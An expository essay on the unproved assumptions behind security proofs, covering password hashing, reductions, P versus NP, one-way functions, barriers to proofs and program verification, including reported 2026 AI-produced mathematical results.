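# Unproved assumptions in security and safety proofs: how they are justified and what they limit

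## What a security proof shows and what it takes for granted

A security proof is a mathematical argument that a system resists a stated kind of attack if certain assumptions, which the argument does not prove, are true. Cryptographers have worked with such proofs since 1982, when Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined precisely what an encryption scheme should achieve and proved that a particular scheme achieved it if a certain mathematical problem was hard. Rogaway (2004) recounts in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* that before then, the only reason to trust a scheme was that smart people had failed to break it. Proofs still depend on that kind of judgement, because they are "ultimately only as good as the assumptions they are based on", as Goldwasser and Kalai (2015) wrote in *Cryptographic Assumptions*, and somebody has to decide whether those assumptions hold.

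### A login system that stores no passwords

Logging in to a computer is a good example because the proof takes only a few lines. A computer needs something to check passwords against, and early time-sharing systems (single machines that many people used at once) kept a file of everyone's password. *Password Security* (Morris and Thompson, 1978) describes how one such file was exposed at MIT in the early 1960s. Two administrators were editing different files when a software error swapped their temporary copies, and the password file appeared on every terminal at login. Backup tapes also held copies of the file, and anyone who could get at a tape could read it.

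The Unix operating system first used a file like that, then replaced it with one that stores only a scrambled version of each password. At login, the computer scrambles whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored version.

Today the scrambling is done by a hash function, a public procedure that turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the hash value. SHA-256, a standard hash function, produces 256 bits. The server's file holds H(password) for each user, where H is the hash function. H has to be a one-way function, meaning it is easy to compute and hard to reverse on random inputs.

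To reverse a stored hash value, an attacker does not need Alice's actual password. The server compares only hash values, so any input with the same hash value will work. Such an input is called a preimage of the stored value. Boneh's *ID protocols*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, therefore requires that, given H(x), it be hard to find any y with H(y) = H(x). A collision is two different inputs with the same hash value, and the attacker can choose both. Finding one does not give the attacker access to Alice's account. For example, finding a collision in MD5, an older hash function, takes only about 2<sup>16</sup> operations, according to the University of Namur course text *Identification Protocols*. Those collisions do not let anyone reverse a stored MD5 value, though the text's advice to stop using MD5 is still right.

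Whether a security claim is true can depend on exactly how its terms are defined. In *Cryptographic Hash-Function Basics*, Rogaway and Shrimpton (2004) separated three informally defined properties from a standard reference book into seven precise ones. The book's claim that collision resistance implies second-preimage resistance (given one input, it is hard to find another with the same hash value) is true under two of the precise readings and false under a third. The usual definition of preimage resistance also assumes that H is drawn at random from a family of functions. A login system uses one fixed function that everybody knows, so they had to add a stronger definition to cover that case.

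### The proof

A proof also needs an attacker model, a precise statement of what the attacker can see and do and what resources it has. Boneh distinguishes an attacker who has only what the server stores, one who also eavesdrops on logins, and one who poses as the server, as a fake cash machine does. Password login fails against the eavesdropper, who learns the password by observing a login. The Namur text therefore proves security only against an attacker who copies the server's whole database once and then tries to log in.

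The text defines security by a game. A challenger picks a random password, computes the value that the server would store, and gives that value to the attacker, who wins by replying with a string that the server accepts. The system is secure if every feasible attacker wins with negligible probability. When the server stores plain passwords, the attacker wins every time by sending back the value it received. When the server stores hashes, the system is provably secure against this attacker if the hash function H is one-way.

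The proof is a reduction: it shows that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve the problem assumed to be hard. Suppose a program B wins the game, and let y be the hash of a random, undisclosed password. To look for a preimage of y, we give y to B as though it were a line from a stolen file. It is indistinguishable from a real line, which is also just the hash of a random password. B returns a string s. The server accepts s only when H(s) = y, so whenever B wins, s is a preimage of y. B therefore reverses the hash as often as it wins the game, and in the same time. If no feasible program can reverse H, then no feasible program can win the game.

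Bellare (1999), in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, describes a reduction as a "wrapper" around the attacker's program that turns it into a program for the hard problem. Here the wrapper does almost nothing. If the thief instead takes a file of N users and wants to break into any one account, the wrapper has to put y on a random line and fill the other lines with hashes of passwords it picked. If B breaks into some account with probability p, that account is the one holding y with probability 1/N, so the wrapper reverses the hash with probability only p/N, and the guarantee for a million users is a million times weaker than for one.

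A real attack matches this loss, though sometimes such a loss only means that nobody has found a better proof. The thief hashes each guess once and looks for the result anywhere in the file. In Boneh's example, the networking site LinkedIn lost about six million password hashes in 2012, and six days of such guessing recovered 90% of the passwords. The remedy is a salt, a random string for each user that the server stores and hashes together with the password, so the thief has to repeat the work for every user.

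### If A, then secure

The reduction proves security on the assumption that H is one-way, but it provides no evidence that H is one-way. Partly for this reason, Damgård finds the term "provable security" misleading in *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography*. Bellare sometimes preferred "reductionist security". Nobody has proved that SHA-256 or any other function is one-way, and lecture notes from MIT give no reason to expect a proof soon.

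A can be false while the theorem stays true. Multics, a time-sharing system of the 1960s and 1970s, also stored its passwords in scrambled form. The programmer Tom Van Vleck had squared each password and masked off some of the bits. Van Vleck writes in *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security* that an Air Force team obtained the file and needed only a few hundred tries to undo the scrambling. The theorem still holds for Multics: if squaring and masking is one-way, a stolen file gives no way in. But A was false, because the team could reverse the squaring and masking.

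Some critics, including Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, have concluded that proofs of this kind are of questionable value. Damgård answers that a reduction rules out shortcuts, which are how designs usually fail. Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of PKCS#1, a widely used standard for encrypting with the RSA function, without reversing RSA, because error messages from the decrypting machine gave away enough information. Even a very loose reduction to the RSA problem would have excluded that attack. Bellare reports that OAEP, the proof-backed method that replaced the old one, withstood Bleichenbacher's attack although its designers had not anticipated it. The proof therefore lets people stop looking for flaws in the protocol, within the attacker model, and spend their effort on A.

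### Mathematical, empirical and modelling assumptions

A is a mathematical assumption about a function, and its truth does not depend on who is attacking. A good enough algorithm would refute it, and the evidence for it is mostly failed attempts to find one. For the scrambling method of early Unix, Morris and Thompson could cite more than five years of substantial effort with few successes.

Other assumptions are empirical, and the main one here is how much computing the attacker can do. Cryptographers express the work needed for the best known attack as a security level in bits, where n bits means about 2<sup>n</sup> operations. In the Namur text's test, an ordinary password-guessing program made 11.7 billion SHA-256 guesses a second on one machine. At that speed, trying every seven-character password made of lower-case letters and digits (about 36 bits) takes seven seconds. A random password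 with 80 bits, the strength the text suggests, would take the same machine more than three million years. Morris and Thompson's computer needed 1.25 milliseconds per guess in 1978, with a different scrambling function. Guessing has become some 15 million times faster since then, so a password that was safe in 1978 can be easy to guess now, even if nobody has learned anything new about reversing hashes.

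Modelling assumptions connect the definitions in the proof to the system that people use. The theorem is about a password drawn at random from a large set. Morris and Thompson describe an installation that tried to guarantee this by issuing the passwords itself, each with eight characters from lower-case letters and digits. Searching all such strings would have taken 112 years. But the random-number generator behind the passwords had only 2<sup>15</sup> possible starting values, so it could produce at most 32,768 different passwords, and an attacker tried them all in about a minute. The scrambling function was as hard to reverse as before and the computer was no faster, but the 112-year estimate wrongly assumed that any of the strings could have been issued.

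People who choose their own passwords do no better. Of 3,289 passwords that Morris and Thompson collected from users, 86% were very short, consisted of five or six letters, or appeared in a dictionary or list of names. The attacker model can also leave out the real attacker. The theorem about stolen files doesn't cover malware on the user's own computer, which reads the password as the user types it. *Passwords*, from Berkeley's CS 161 textbook, calls passwords "fundamentally insecure in this threat model".

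The kinds overlap. For example, people's choice of weak passwords is both an empirical fact and a mismatch between the definition and the system. Sorting assumptions is still useful because the evidence for each kind comes from a different source. A cryptanalyst can give an opinion on A, but only someone who had looked at that installation's generator could have known about the 32,768 passwords.

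### Security as a story

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, used the same password file to explain how security experts think. His *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a fictional dialogue between a philanthropist and a security professional. The philanthropist wants to encrypt the file and hide the key elsewhere on the disk. The professional asks why not hide seven keys in seven places. The seven hiding places would not be independent obstacles, since an attacker who has read the file and one key has probably found a way to read the whole disk. Hashing the passwords keeps the system secure even if someone reads the file, so its security no longer depends on assuming that the file is unreadable.

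Yudkowsky generalises from this that a system's security rests on a story about why it is safe, and that a good designer tries to remove assumptions from the story before adding defences against particular attacks. Extra defences are still useful as a backup, so the professional would keep restricting access to the file in case the hash is "secretly broken". The assumptions' truth matters as well as their number, because two true assumptions are better than one false one. The hashed system, for example, needs both a one-way function and unpredictable passwords, while the old system needed only a secret file, but the backup tapes had already made it unsafe to assume the file would stay secret.

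In the dialogue, Yudkowsky also recommends wording assumptions as neutral statements that a person can check, rather than as "Nobody can guess the password", which only restates the hope. His examples are that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy (as unpredictable as a random choice among 2<sup>50</sup> possibilities) and that no attacker gets more than a trillion tries. The limit on tries follows from three narrower assumptions: the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, the attack lasts under a month, and the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. Together these allow about 780 billion tries, and even a full trillion would give the attacker less than one chance in a thousand of guessing a password.

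Those figures apply to an attacker at the login prompt. A thief with the file faces no delay between attempts. If the server used plain SHA-256, the Namur machine would make its trillion guesses in under a minute and a half and exhaust all 2<sup>50</sup> possibilities in about 27 hours. The security argument can fail even if the statement about entropy is true, because the limit on tries assumed a different kind of attacker. A reader can find this error with one division when the assumptions are stated in this form, but the claim "Nobody can guess the password" would have hidden it.

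*Security Mindset*, a wiki page by Abram Demski last edited in 2022, draws three criteria for a good security argument from Yudkowsky's dialogue and its sequel. The argument should make as few assumptions as possible, since each could be wrong; each assumption should be very certain on its own; and the conclusion should be a meaningful guarantee. An argument can meet one criterion at the expense of another. For example, a proof could make only one assumption, that the system is secure, and Damgård warns that careless proofs come close to this. Goldwasser and Kalai guard against it by asking for hardness assumptions that are independent of the construction they support. A designer can also make the assumptions very safe by proving almost nothing, for instance by choosing an attacker too weak to matter.

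By these criteria the login system does fairly well. Its guarantee, that a thief cannot log in with a copied password file, is narrow but worth having. Its weak point is certainty about the passwords. Hashing removed the doubtful assumption that the file would stay secret, but it also hid the evidence about which passwords people chose. Morris and Thompson changed the Unix program to urge longer passwords on users, and judged that a user who cooperated was "very safe indeed". An essay excerpted in Schneier on Security's *Good Essay on the History of Bad Password Policies* objects that they never tested this, and that once administrators hashed their files nobody could look at the passwords and find out.

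### What "reasonable" means

Since no proof of A is available, the most anyone can ask is that it be reasonable, meaning that informed people accept it without proof for reasons they can state. Goldwasser and Kalai complained in 2015 that their field had no agreed standard for this. The definition requires both informed people and stated reasons. Van Vleck had a reason for the Multics scrambling, which was that people can take square roots and so some bits had to be discarded, but by Van Vleck's own account it was not a cryptanalyst's reason. Morris and Thompson published their method, invited attacks on it and reported the results. They wrote that hashed passwords seemed reasonably secure "in the absence of serious attention of experts in the field", so readers who expected such attention knew not to rely on that judgment.

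## Why these assumptions cannot be proved

Assumptions lack proofs for different reasons. Whether one-way functions exist is an open mathematical question that someone may yet answer. No theorem can settle how many machines a thief owns or whether a server behaves as the definitions describe, because these are questions about the world. The collision resistance of a single hash function such as SHA-256 is partly a claim about what people know, though it looks purely mathematical.

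### One-way functions and P versus NP

A proof that a one-way function exists would also settle whether P equals NP, which has been an open question since 1971. P is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every set of 300. If P = NP, a fast method exists for this problem and for every other problem in NP.

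Suppose that P = NP, and let f be any function that is easy to compute. Given a value y, we want to find a preimage, meaning some x with f(x) = y. *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (Kabanets and Andrews, 2011) outlines the argument: guess an x, check whether f(x) = y, and rely on P = NP to make the search efficient. Since a real computer cannot guess, it builds x one bit at a time. It first determines whether y has a preimage that begins with 0. This problem is in NP because a proposed preimage can be checked by computing f once, so if P = NP the computer can solve it quickly. If such a preimage exists, the computer sets the first bit to 0, and otherwise to 1, then repeats the process for the next bit. For a 256-bit input, it finds a complete preimage in 256 steps.

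The argument uses only the fact that f is easy to compute. So if P = NP, there are no one-way functions, and a proof that one exists would also prove P ≠ NP. Fortnow described P versus NP as still open on 3 December 2026, so nobody has proved that one-way functions exist.

### Hard on some inputs or hard on most

Proving P ≠ NP would not by itself prove that one-way functions exist. Corrigan-Gibbs and Kalai (2024) explain in *Open questions* that P ≠ NP would guarantee only that some inputs are hard, whereas a one-way function must be hard to reverse on most inputs. Barak (2017) states this requirement precisely in *The Complexity of Public-Key Cryptography*. An attacker receives F(r), where F is the function and r is a random string of n bits. For every polynomial-time attacker and every constant c, the probability of finding a preimage must be less than 1/n<sup>c</sup> once n is large enough.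 A hash function that an attacker could reverse for 99 passwords out of 100 would be useless for a login system, even if the remaining password were very hard to recover.

*A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) sorts the possibilities into five worlds, any of which might be ours. The table follows the one-line definitions in a talk about the paper with the same title (Portela, 2016).

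| World | What is true there | Cryptography there |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP | None that relies on hard problems |
| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case but feasible on average | Hardly better than in Algorithmica |
| Pessiland | NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | No use for the hard problems |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | Password hashing, secret-key encryption and digital signatures |
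| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | All of that, and strangers can agree on a secret over an open line |

Impagliazzo explains the differences with a story about Professor Grouse, the teacher who set the young Gauss the problem of adding the numbers from 1 to 100. Grouse wants revenge, and needs a problem that Gauss cannot solve but that Grouse can later answer in front of the class. Such problems do not exist in Algorithmica, and in Heuristica they are hard to find. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that takes Gauss more than a day, and a year to find one that takes him more than a month. Cryptography would fail in Heuristica because an attacker is usually willing to spend far more effort than an honest user spends on each login.

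In Pessiland, Grouse can easily produce problems that Gauss can't solve, but Grouse can't solve them either. Suppose Grouse had a program that turned random bits into a hard problem together with its solution. Computing the problem from the bits would be easy, and in Pessiland every function that is easy to compute is also easy to reverse. Gauss could therefore find random bits that produce the problem, run the same program on them and read off the solution. A login system needs the kind of problem Grouse can't produce, because the user has to know a solution (the password) to a problem (the hash value) that nobody else can solve.

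One candidate for such a problem is a version of Fortnow's Facebook puzzle. Barak describes a network in which any two people are friends with probability 1/2. The builder then plants a clique by picking some people at random and making them all friends with one another, and so knows where it is. In a network of a million people, the largest clique that arises by chance almost certainly has fewer than 40 members, and a simple greedy search finds one of about 20. When Barak wrote in 2017, nobody had a polynomial-time method for finding a planted clique much smaller than the square root of the number of people, here 1,000. If finding such a clique is hard, one-way functions exist, but nobody has derived that hardness from P ≠ NP.

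A proof of P ≠ NP would thus rule out only Algorithmica. Proving that one-way functions exist would also require ruling out Heuristica and Pessiland. Leonid Levin constructed a function that is one-way if any function is, so it would be enough to prove that this function is one-way, but that doesn't make a proof any easier to find.

### Barriers to a proof

To prove P ≠ NP, one has to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including algorithms nobody has thought of. Fortnow gives the example that the proof would have to cover every possible setting of a neural network's weights. Researchers have also proved that whole families of techniques cannot succeed. Maier (2026) counts three such barriers in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*.

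In 1975, Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay found the first barrier to settling whether P equals NP. They imagined giving every algorithm access to an oracle, a black box that answers some fixed kind of question in one step. They showed that P equals NP with one choice of oracle but not with another. Many arguments work the same way whatever the oracle is, and such an argument cannot settle the question, because its conclusion would be false for one of the two oracles. Diagonalization usually has this weakness. It constructs a problem whose correct answer differs, on at least one input, from the output of each algorithm on a list, and the construction works whether or not the algorithms have an oracle.

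In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found an obstacle that comes from cryptography itself. Their paper, *Natural Proofs*, is about circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. Every fast algorithm corresponds to a family of small circuits, so a proof that some NP problem has no small circuits would show that P ≠ NP. The usual plan is to find a property that marks a function as complicated, and then to show that the function of interest has it. Razborov and Rudich called a proof natural if the property meets three conditions:

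- No function with small circuits has the property.
- A fair share of all functions on n-bit inputs have it, so that a random function has it with at least some modest probability.
- Given the complete table of a function's values, which has 2<sup>n</sup> entries, an algorithm can test for the property in time polynomial in the size of the table.

The known proofs that particular functions need large circuits covered only restricted kinds of circuit, and most of them fitted this description. Razborov and Rudich showed that such a property could also be used to break ciphers. A pseudorandom function has a secret key and is easy to compute, but no feasible attacker can tell it from a function chosen at random. Cryptographers know how to build one from any one-way function. An attacker given a table of a function's values could test it for the property. A pseudorandom function would never pass,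 because it has small circuits, while a random function would pass fairly often. The attacker could therefore tell the two apart, which a pseudorandom function is supposed to prevent.

The test is slow because the table is long, but the table's length depends on the length of the inputs, which can be much shorter than the key. With a key of 10,000 bits and inputs of 100 bits, for example, the table has 2<sup>100</sup> entries, while there are 2<sup>10,000</sup> keys to try. As the key grows, the test becomes far faster than trying every key. If, as users of cryptography hope, pseudorandom functions exist that resist even attacks this fast, then no natural proof can show that an NP problem lacks small circuits, and a large class of methods for proving that cryptography is strong must fail.

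That result itself depends on an unproved assumption, but for some problems the assumption is not needed. Many key-exchange systems rely on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find the exponent used to produce a given power. Razborov and Rudich showed that no natural proof can establish that this problem needs circuits of exponential size. If such a proof existed, the problem would be hard enough to build strong pseudorandom functions, but the property used in the proof would also break those functions.

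P ≠ NP may still be provable despite these barriers. A proof could avoid the natural-proofs barrier by using a property that very few functions have, as diagonalization does by targeting a single function. But a proof by diagonalization must also avoid the 1975 barrier and a third one that Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson found in 2008, which covers many proofs that add algebraic methods to diagonalization.

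### Conjectures that became theorems in 2026

Some conjectures that computer scientists had been using as assumptions are now theorems. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems in mathematics, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). One proves the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to find an approximate answer even slightly better than the standard method gives (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). Another manuscript proves that L = BPL, which means random choices add no power to a computation with very little memory.

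P ≠ NP remains a conjecture despite both results. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so the optimization problems in the Unique Games theorem could still be easy if P = NP. L = BPL shows that computers can do some computations without randomness, which doesn't prove that any problem is hard.

In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow named the Unique Games Conjecture and the strong exponential-time hypothesis as assumptions that nobody could be fully confident in but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove soon. The Unique Games Conjecture has since been proved, while the strong exponential-time hypothesis is false because it implies the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in 2026. The two had much the same standing in 2016, so their acceptance as assumptions did not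 show whether either was true.

The result closest to P versus NP came on 23 November, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP. Leslie Valiant proposed this algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP in the late 1970s. It compares the permanent and the determinant of a square grid of numbers. The permanent is the sum of the products obtained by choosing one entry from each row and column in every possible way. The determinant, which is easy to compute, is the same sum with minus signs on half the products. Anthropic proved that any circuit of additions and multiplications that computes the permanent of an n × n grid needs at least 2<sup>Ω((log n)<sup>4/3</sup>)</sup> gates, where Ω hides a constant factor. This bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) writes that both proofs end with a diagonalization, which should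 be how they get past the natural-proofs barrier.

In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow explains why the theorem does not settle P versus NP. Algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary computation, so a task can be hard for them without being hard for a computer. They are also easier to analyse. A randomised algorithm can quickly test whether an algebraic circuit always computes zero, whereas the matching question about ordinary logic circuits is NP-complete (among the hardest problems in NP) even for circuits two layers deep.

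Experts disagree about how far away a proof of P ≠ NP is. Within a day of the VP ≠ VNP papers, OpenAI also proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which includes a proof that no algebraic method can do better. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, had never expected such a lower bound to be much easier than P ≠ NP, and now felt that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". Fortnow does not expect to see one "in my lifetime by man or machine" because, he says, nobody has a good approach. A reader replied on the blog that people could once have said the same of the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, which also required ruling out infinitely many arrangements. Fortnow is right that the November lower bounds apply only to algebraic computation, not to the general case. But recent forecasts in this area have been poor. Computational Complexity's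 *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) admits that in January 2026 Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch thought the Unique Games Conjecture would take another 10 to 20 years.

### Why a proof of P ≠ NP would not cover SHA-256

P ≠ NP is an asymptotic claim about how the number of steps grows as inputs grow without limit. The definition of a one-way function is also asymptotic, since its condition applies only when n is large enough. SHA-256 has one output length, and a theorem about all sufficiently large n doesn't establish anything about n = 256. The bound for the permanent shows how large n can get before an asymptotic result becomes informative. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the bound for a grid with n = 2<sup>27</sup> rows (about 134 million) would be 2<sup>81</sup> gates, which is only n<sup>3</sup>. Ordinary elimination takes about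 n<sup>3</sup> steps to find the determinant, which is the easier of the two quantities to compute.

Proving or disproving P = NP would not by itself settle whether SHA-256 is secure. If P ≠ NP, somebody might still find a quick way to reverse it, because the hard problems could be other ones. SHA-256 could also remain safe in practice if P = NP, because the algorithm for solving NP problems might be too slow to use.

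A login system needs a concrete claim, which states how much computation an attack takes at one fixed size. An example is the claim that no circuit with fewer than 2<sup>100</sup> gates can find a preimage of SHA-256(x), for a random 256-bit x, with a probability of more than one in a trillion. This is an exact mathematical statement, and in principle one could check it by going through every circuit under that size, though there are far too many for any computer. Nobody has a proof of it or knows how to find one, so it is unproved in the ordinary sense.

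The corresponding claim for collisions, that no efficient algorithm outputs one, is false. *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2007) makes the argument for any hash function with a fixed output length. There are 2<sup>257</sup> − 1 strings of at most 256 bits, but SHA-256 has only 2<sup>256</sup> possible values, so at least two of these strings have the same hash. A program that only prints those two strings contains at most 64 bytes of data and finishes at once. An efficient algorithm that outputs a SHA-256 collision therefore exists, and any definition of "efficient" that allows useful programs also allows this one.

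Preimage resistance does not have this problem, because the attacker must find a preimage of a value the challenger picks at random, and a short program cannot contain a preimage for every possible value.

When people call SHA-256 collision resistant, they can only mean that nobody knows a program that outputs a collision, which is two different strings with the same hash. Rogaway's phrase for this is "no efficient algorithm known to man", and he notes that such a statement seems to lie outside mathematics. Cryptography Engineering's *A footnote on collision-resistance* jokes that a formal version would have to say that SHA-512 is probably still safe because Xiaoyun Wang's laboratory, which is known for breaking hash functions, has run out of coffee. A claim of this kind can also become false without any change in the mathematical facts, once someone finds a collision.

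Theorists usually avoid the difficulty by defining collision resistance for a large family of hash functions. The attacker learns which function to attack only after it is chosen at random, so a program with one collision written into it almost always fails. Rogaway objects that this does not describe real hash functions. The US standards agency NIST never indicated that it had picked SHA-1, an older standard, at random from a family, and the constant that might count as the random choice doesn't look random. The definition also leaves out cryptanalysts' goal of publishing a collision for the one function in the standard.

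Alternatively, Rogaway proposes keeping the hash function unchanged and changing the form of the theorem. The usual form, "if an attack on the protocol exists, an algorithm that finds collisions exists", is true but useless, because such an algorithm exists whether or not the attack does. Rogaway instead requires an explicit procedure that turns any attack on the protocol into a collision.

Digital signatures are an example. To sign a long message, software usually hashes it and signs the hash value. Suppose an attacker collects some signatures and then forges one on a new message. If the new message has the same hash value as one of the signed messages, the two messages are a collision, and the proof gives a procedure that prints them. If not, the attacker has forged a signature on a new hash value, and so has broken the underlying signature scheme. Anyone who knows how to forge signatures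 therefore knows how to find a collision or break the underlying scheme. This theorem has a complete proof, but the claim that nobody knows a collision is a separate premise, and the only possible support for it is evidence about what people have tried.

### Attackers, machines and models

A proof can show that an attacker who makes fewer than 2<sup>80</sup> guesses will probably fail, but even better mathematics couldn't prove that the attacker will stay below that number. Whether they will depends on how much hardware they own or will buy and how long they are willing to run it, which we have to measure and forecast.

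The same is true of the match between a model and a machine, although computer scientists argued about it for a decade. They disagreed over program verification, the practice of proving that a program does what its specification requires. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked the idea in 1979 in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, discuss it, simplify it and use it in their own work, and that nobody would do this for the proof of a program, which is long and dull. They also pointed out that people start with an informal idea of what a program is for, so the step from that idea to a formal specification has to be informal too.

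The events of 2026 count against De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's argument that only a community of readers can check a proof. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found OpenAI's proof impossible to read without help from AI, and Aaronson reported that apparently almost none of the new proofs had yet been understood by anyone. By late November he nevertheless assumed that proofs from the two companies were correct unless there was evidence otherwise, because the companies had repeatedly backed up their results with Lean, which checks proofs by computer.

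Their point about specifications has held up better. Computational Complexity places the risk in the translation into Lean, because a person or program that mistranslates a theorem will get a valid proof of something else. Many experts can compare the formal statement of a famous conjecture with the one they know, but there may be nobody outside the project who would notice an error in the formal statement for a company's login system.

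Brian Cantwell Smith took the argument further in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). His main example is a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack because its radar had picked up the rising moon. A proof that the software met its specification would not have prevented the alarm, because the designers had not considered that the moon would reflect radar signals. Smith argues that a program and its specification both rest on an incomplete model of the world. A proof only compares the program with the specification, and no mathematical theory covers the relation between the model and the world.

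In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that verification could not guarantee how a program would perform, even in theory. He reasoned that theorems can be proved about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a program running on a computer is a physical process, and knowledge of physical processes comes from observation.

Ten computer scientists responded with a joint letter that called Fetzer's article ill-informed and dangerous. They objected that specialists already knew their proofs were about mathematical models of programs and machines, and that Fetzer had refuted a claim specialists did not make. John Dobson and Brian Randell replied more sympathetically that specialists did understand the limits, but that the public image of verification overstated what it could do.

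Fetzer and the critics who signed the letter agreed that a proof covers a model and that the step from model to machine needs other evidence. They disagreed about whether this made verification pointless, and the critics had the better case. A proof about a model removes one whole source of failure, just as a reduction removes the need to look for shortcuts in a protocol. Engineers can also prove that a program is correct for a detailed model of the processor, and then that the processor's circuit design matches that model. Each such proof replaces an assumption about a large system with an assumption about a smaller part. Only testing can support the last assumption, that the physical chip behaves like the circuit design.

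### What proofs can establish

Some security results need no hardness assumption. The best known is for the one-time pad, a method of encryption in which the key is a random string of bits as long as the message. The sender flips each message bit if the matching key bit is 1 and leaves it alone if the key bit is 0. If an eavesdropper intercepts an encrypted text of n bits, then for each possible n-bit message, exactly one key would have produced that text. All keys are equally likely, so each message leads to the text with the same probability, 1/2<sup>n</sup>, and seeing the text does not change how likely any message is. This holds for an attacker with unlimited computing power, so it would hold even if P = NP.

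The theorem assumes that the key is random and secret and that nobody uses it twice. If a sender encrypts two messages with the same key, an eavesdropper can combine the encrypted texts to cancel out the key and see exactly where the messages differ. The randomness of the key is a modelling assumption, and a poor generator can make it false, as at the installation that Morris and Thompson described. The key also has to be as long as everything the user will ever send, and Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that every method with this kind of secrecy has the same requirement. Most systems instead use short keys and rely on a hardness assumption.

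Reductions are also complete proofs, and they reduce the number of hardness assumptions people need. Barak lists tools that cryptographers have proved possible if and only if one-way functions exist, including pseudorandom functions, digital signatures and commitments (the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope). Most of secret-key cryptography therefore needs only one unproved assumption, that one-way functions exist. Nobody knows how to build public-key encryption from an arbitrary one-way function, so it needs stronger assumptions about problems with more mathematical structure.

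Another way to prove limits on attackers is to count the questions they ask. These proofs replace the hash function with a random oracle, an idealised function that returns an independent random answer to each new question. An attacker who wants a preimage can then learn an input's hash value only by asking for it. If the output has 256 bits, each question succeeds with probability 1/2<sup>256</sup>, so q questions succeed with probability at most about q/2<sup>256</sup>. This bound does not depend on the attacker's computing power, so it would hold even if P = NP.

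As a student, Ralph Merkle used the same idea to let two strangers agree on a secret in public. In the version that Corrigan-Gibbs and Kalai describe, Alice and Bob each pick n random numbers between 1 and n<sup>2</sup> and send each other the hash values. There is a good chance that they have picked a number in common. They recognise it by its hash value and use the number itself as their secret. An eavesdropper sees the same hash value but needs on the order of n<sup>2</sup> hash computations to find the number. If Alice and Bob each compute a million hashes, the eavesdropper needs up to a trillion, which the Namur password-guessing machine would compute in under a minute and a half. Boaz Barak and Mohammad Mahmoody proved in 2009 that no protocol that uses only a random oracle can give the honest parties a significantly larger advantage.

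These bounds apply to attackers who make ordinary queries. A quantum computer can, in a restricted sense, query many inputs at once, and it can find a preimage with roughly the square root of the usual number of queries. In November 2026 an AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, the result rules out very large quantum speedups for a different kind of task, answering yes-or-no questions about a long string of random bits. Like the other bounds, it concerns the number of queries to a black box. SHA-256 is not a black box, because its code is public, so anyone who applies a query bound to a system that uses SHA-256 has to assume that studying the code does not help an attacker.

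## Listing the assumptions, including those the proof leaves out

The proof for the login system names one assumption, that the hash function is one-way. A working system also depends on its salts, its software, its processor and the people who type passwords into it, and the theorem mentions none of them. To find these other assumptions, a designer can write them down one at a time and do four things with each:

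1. State it as a neutral fact, without words such as "secure", "enough" or "works".
2. Mark it as mathematical, empirical or modelling.
3. Write down what would show it to be false.
4. Look for a change to the design that makes it unnecessary.

Wording an assumption neutrally is difficult. In MIRI's dialogue, the philanthropist first offers "The login system works to keep out attackers", which only restates the goal. The next attempts, that the password is "too hard" to guess and has "high-enough" entropy, have the same fault, because what counts as enough depends on what the designer wants. The professional's rule is to keep asking why one believes each statement until the answer no longer mentions success or failure. Each finished statement begins with "I believe", to make the writer stop and check. Yudkowsky presents all this tentatively, calling it "a screwy piece of advice".

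Mathematical assumptions need to be listed with the same care. *On the Semantic Security of NTRU* (2025) points out that RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of the RSA problem, which is to undo RSA's encryption step without the private key. People often say instead that it relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Anyone who can factor can solve the RSA problem, but nobody has shown the converse, so a designer who writes only "factoring is hard" has left out the assumption that users rely on.

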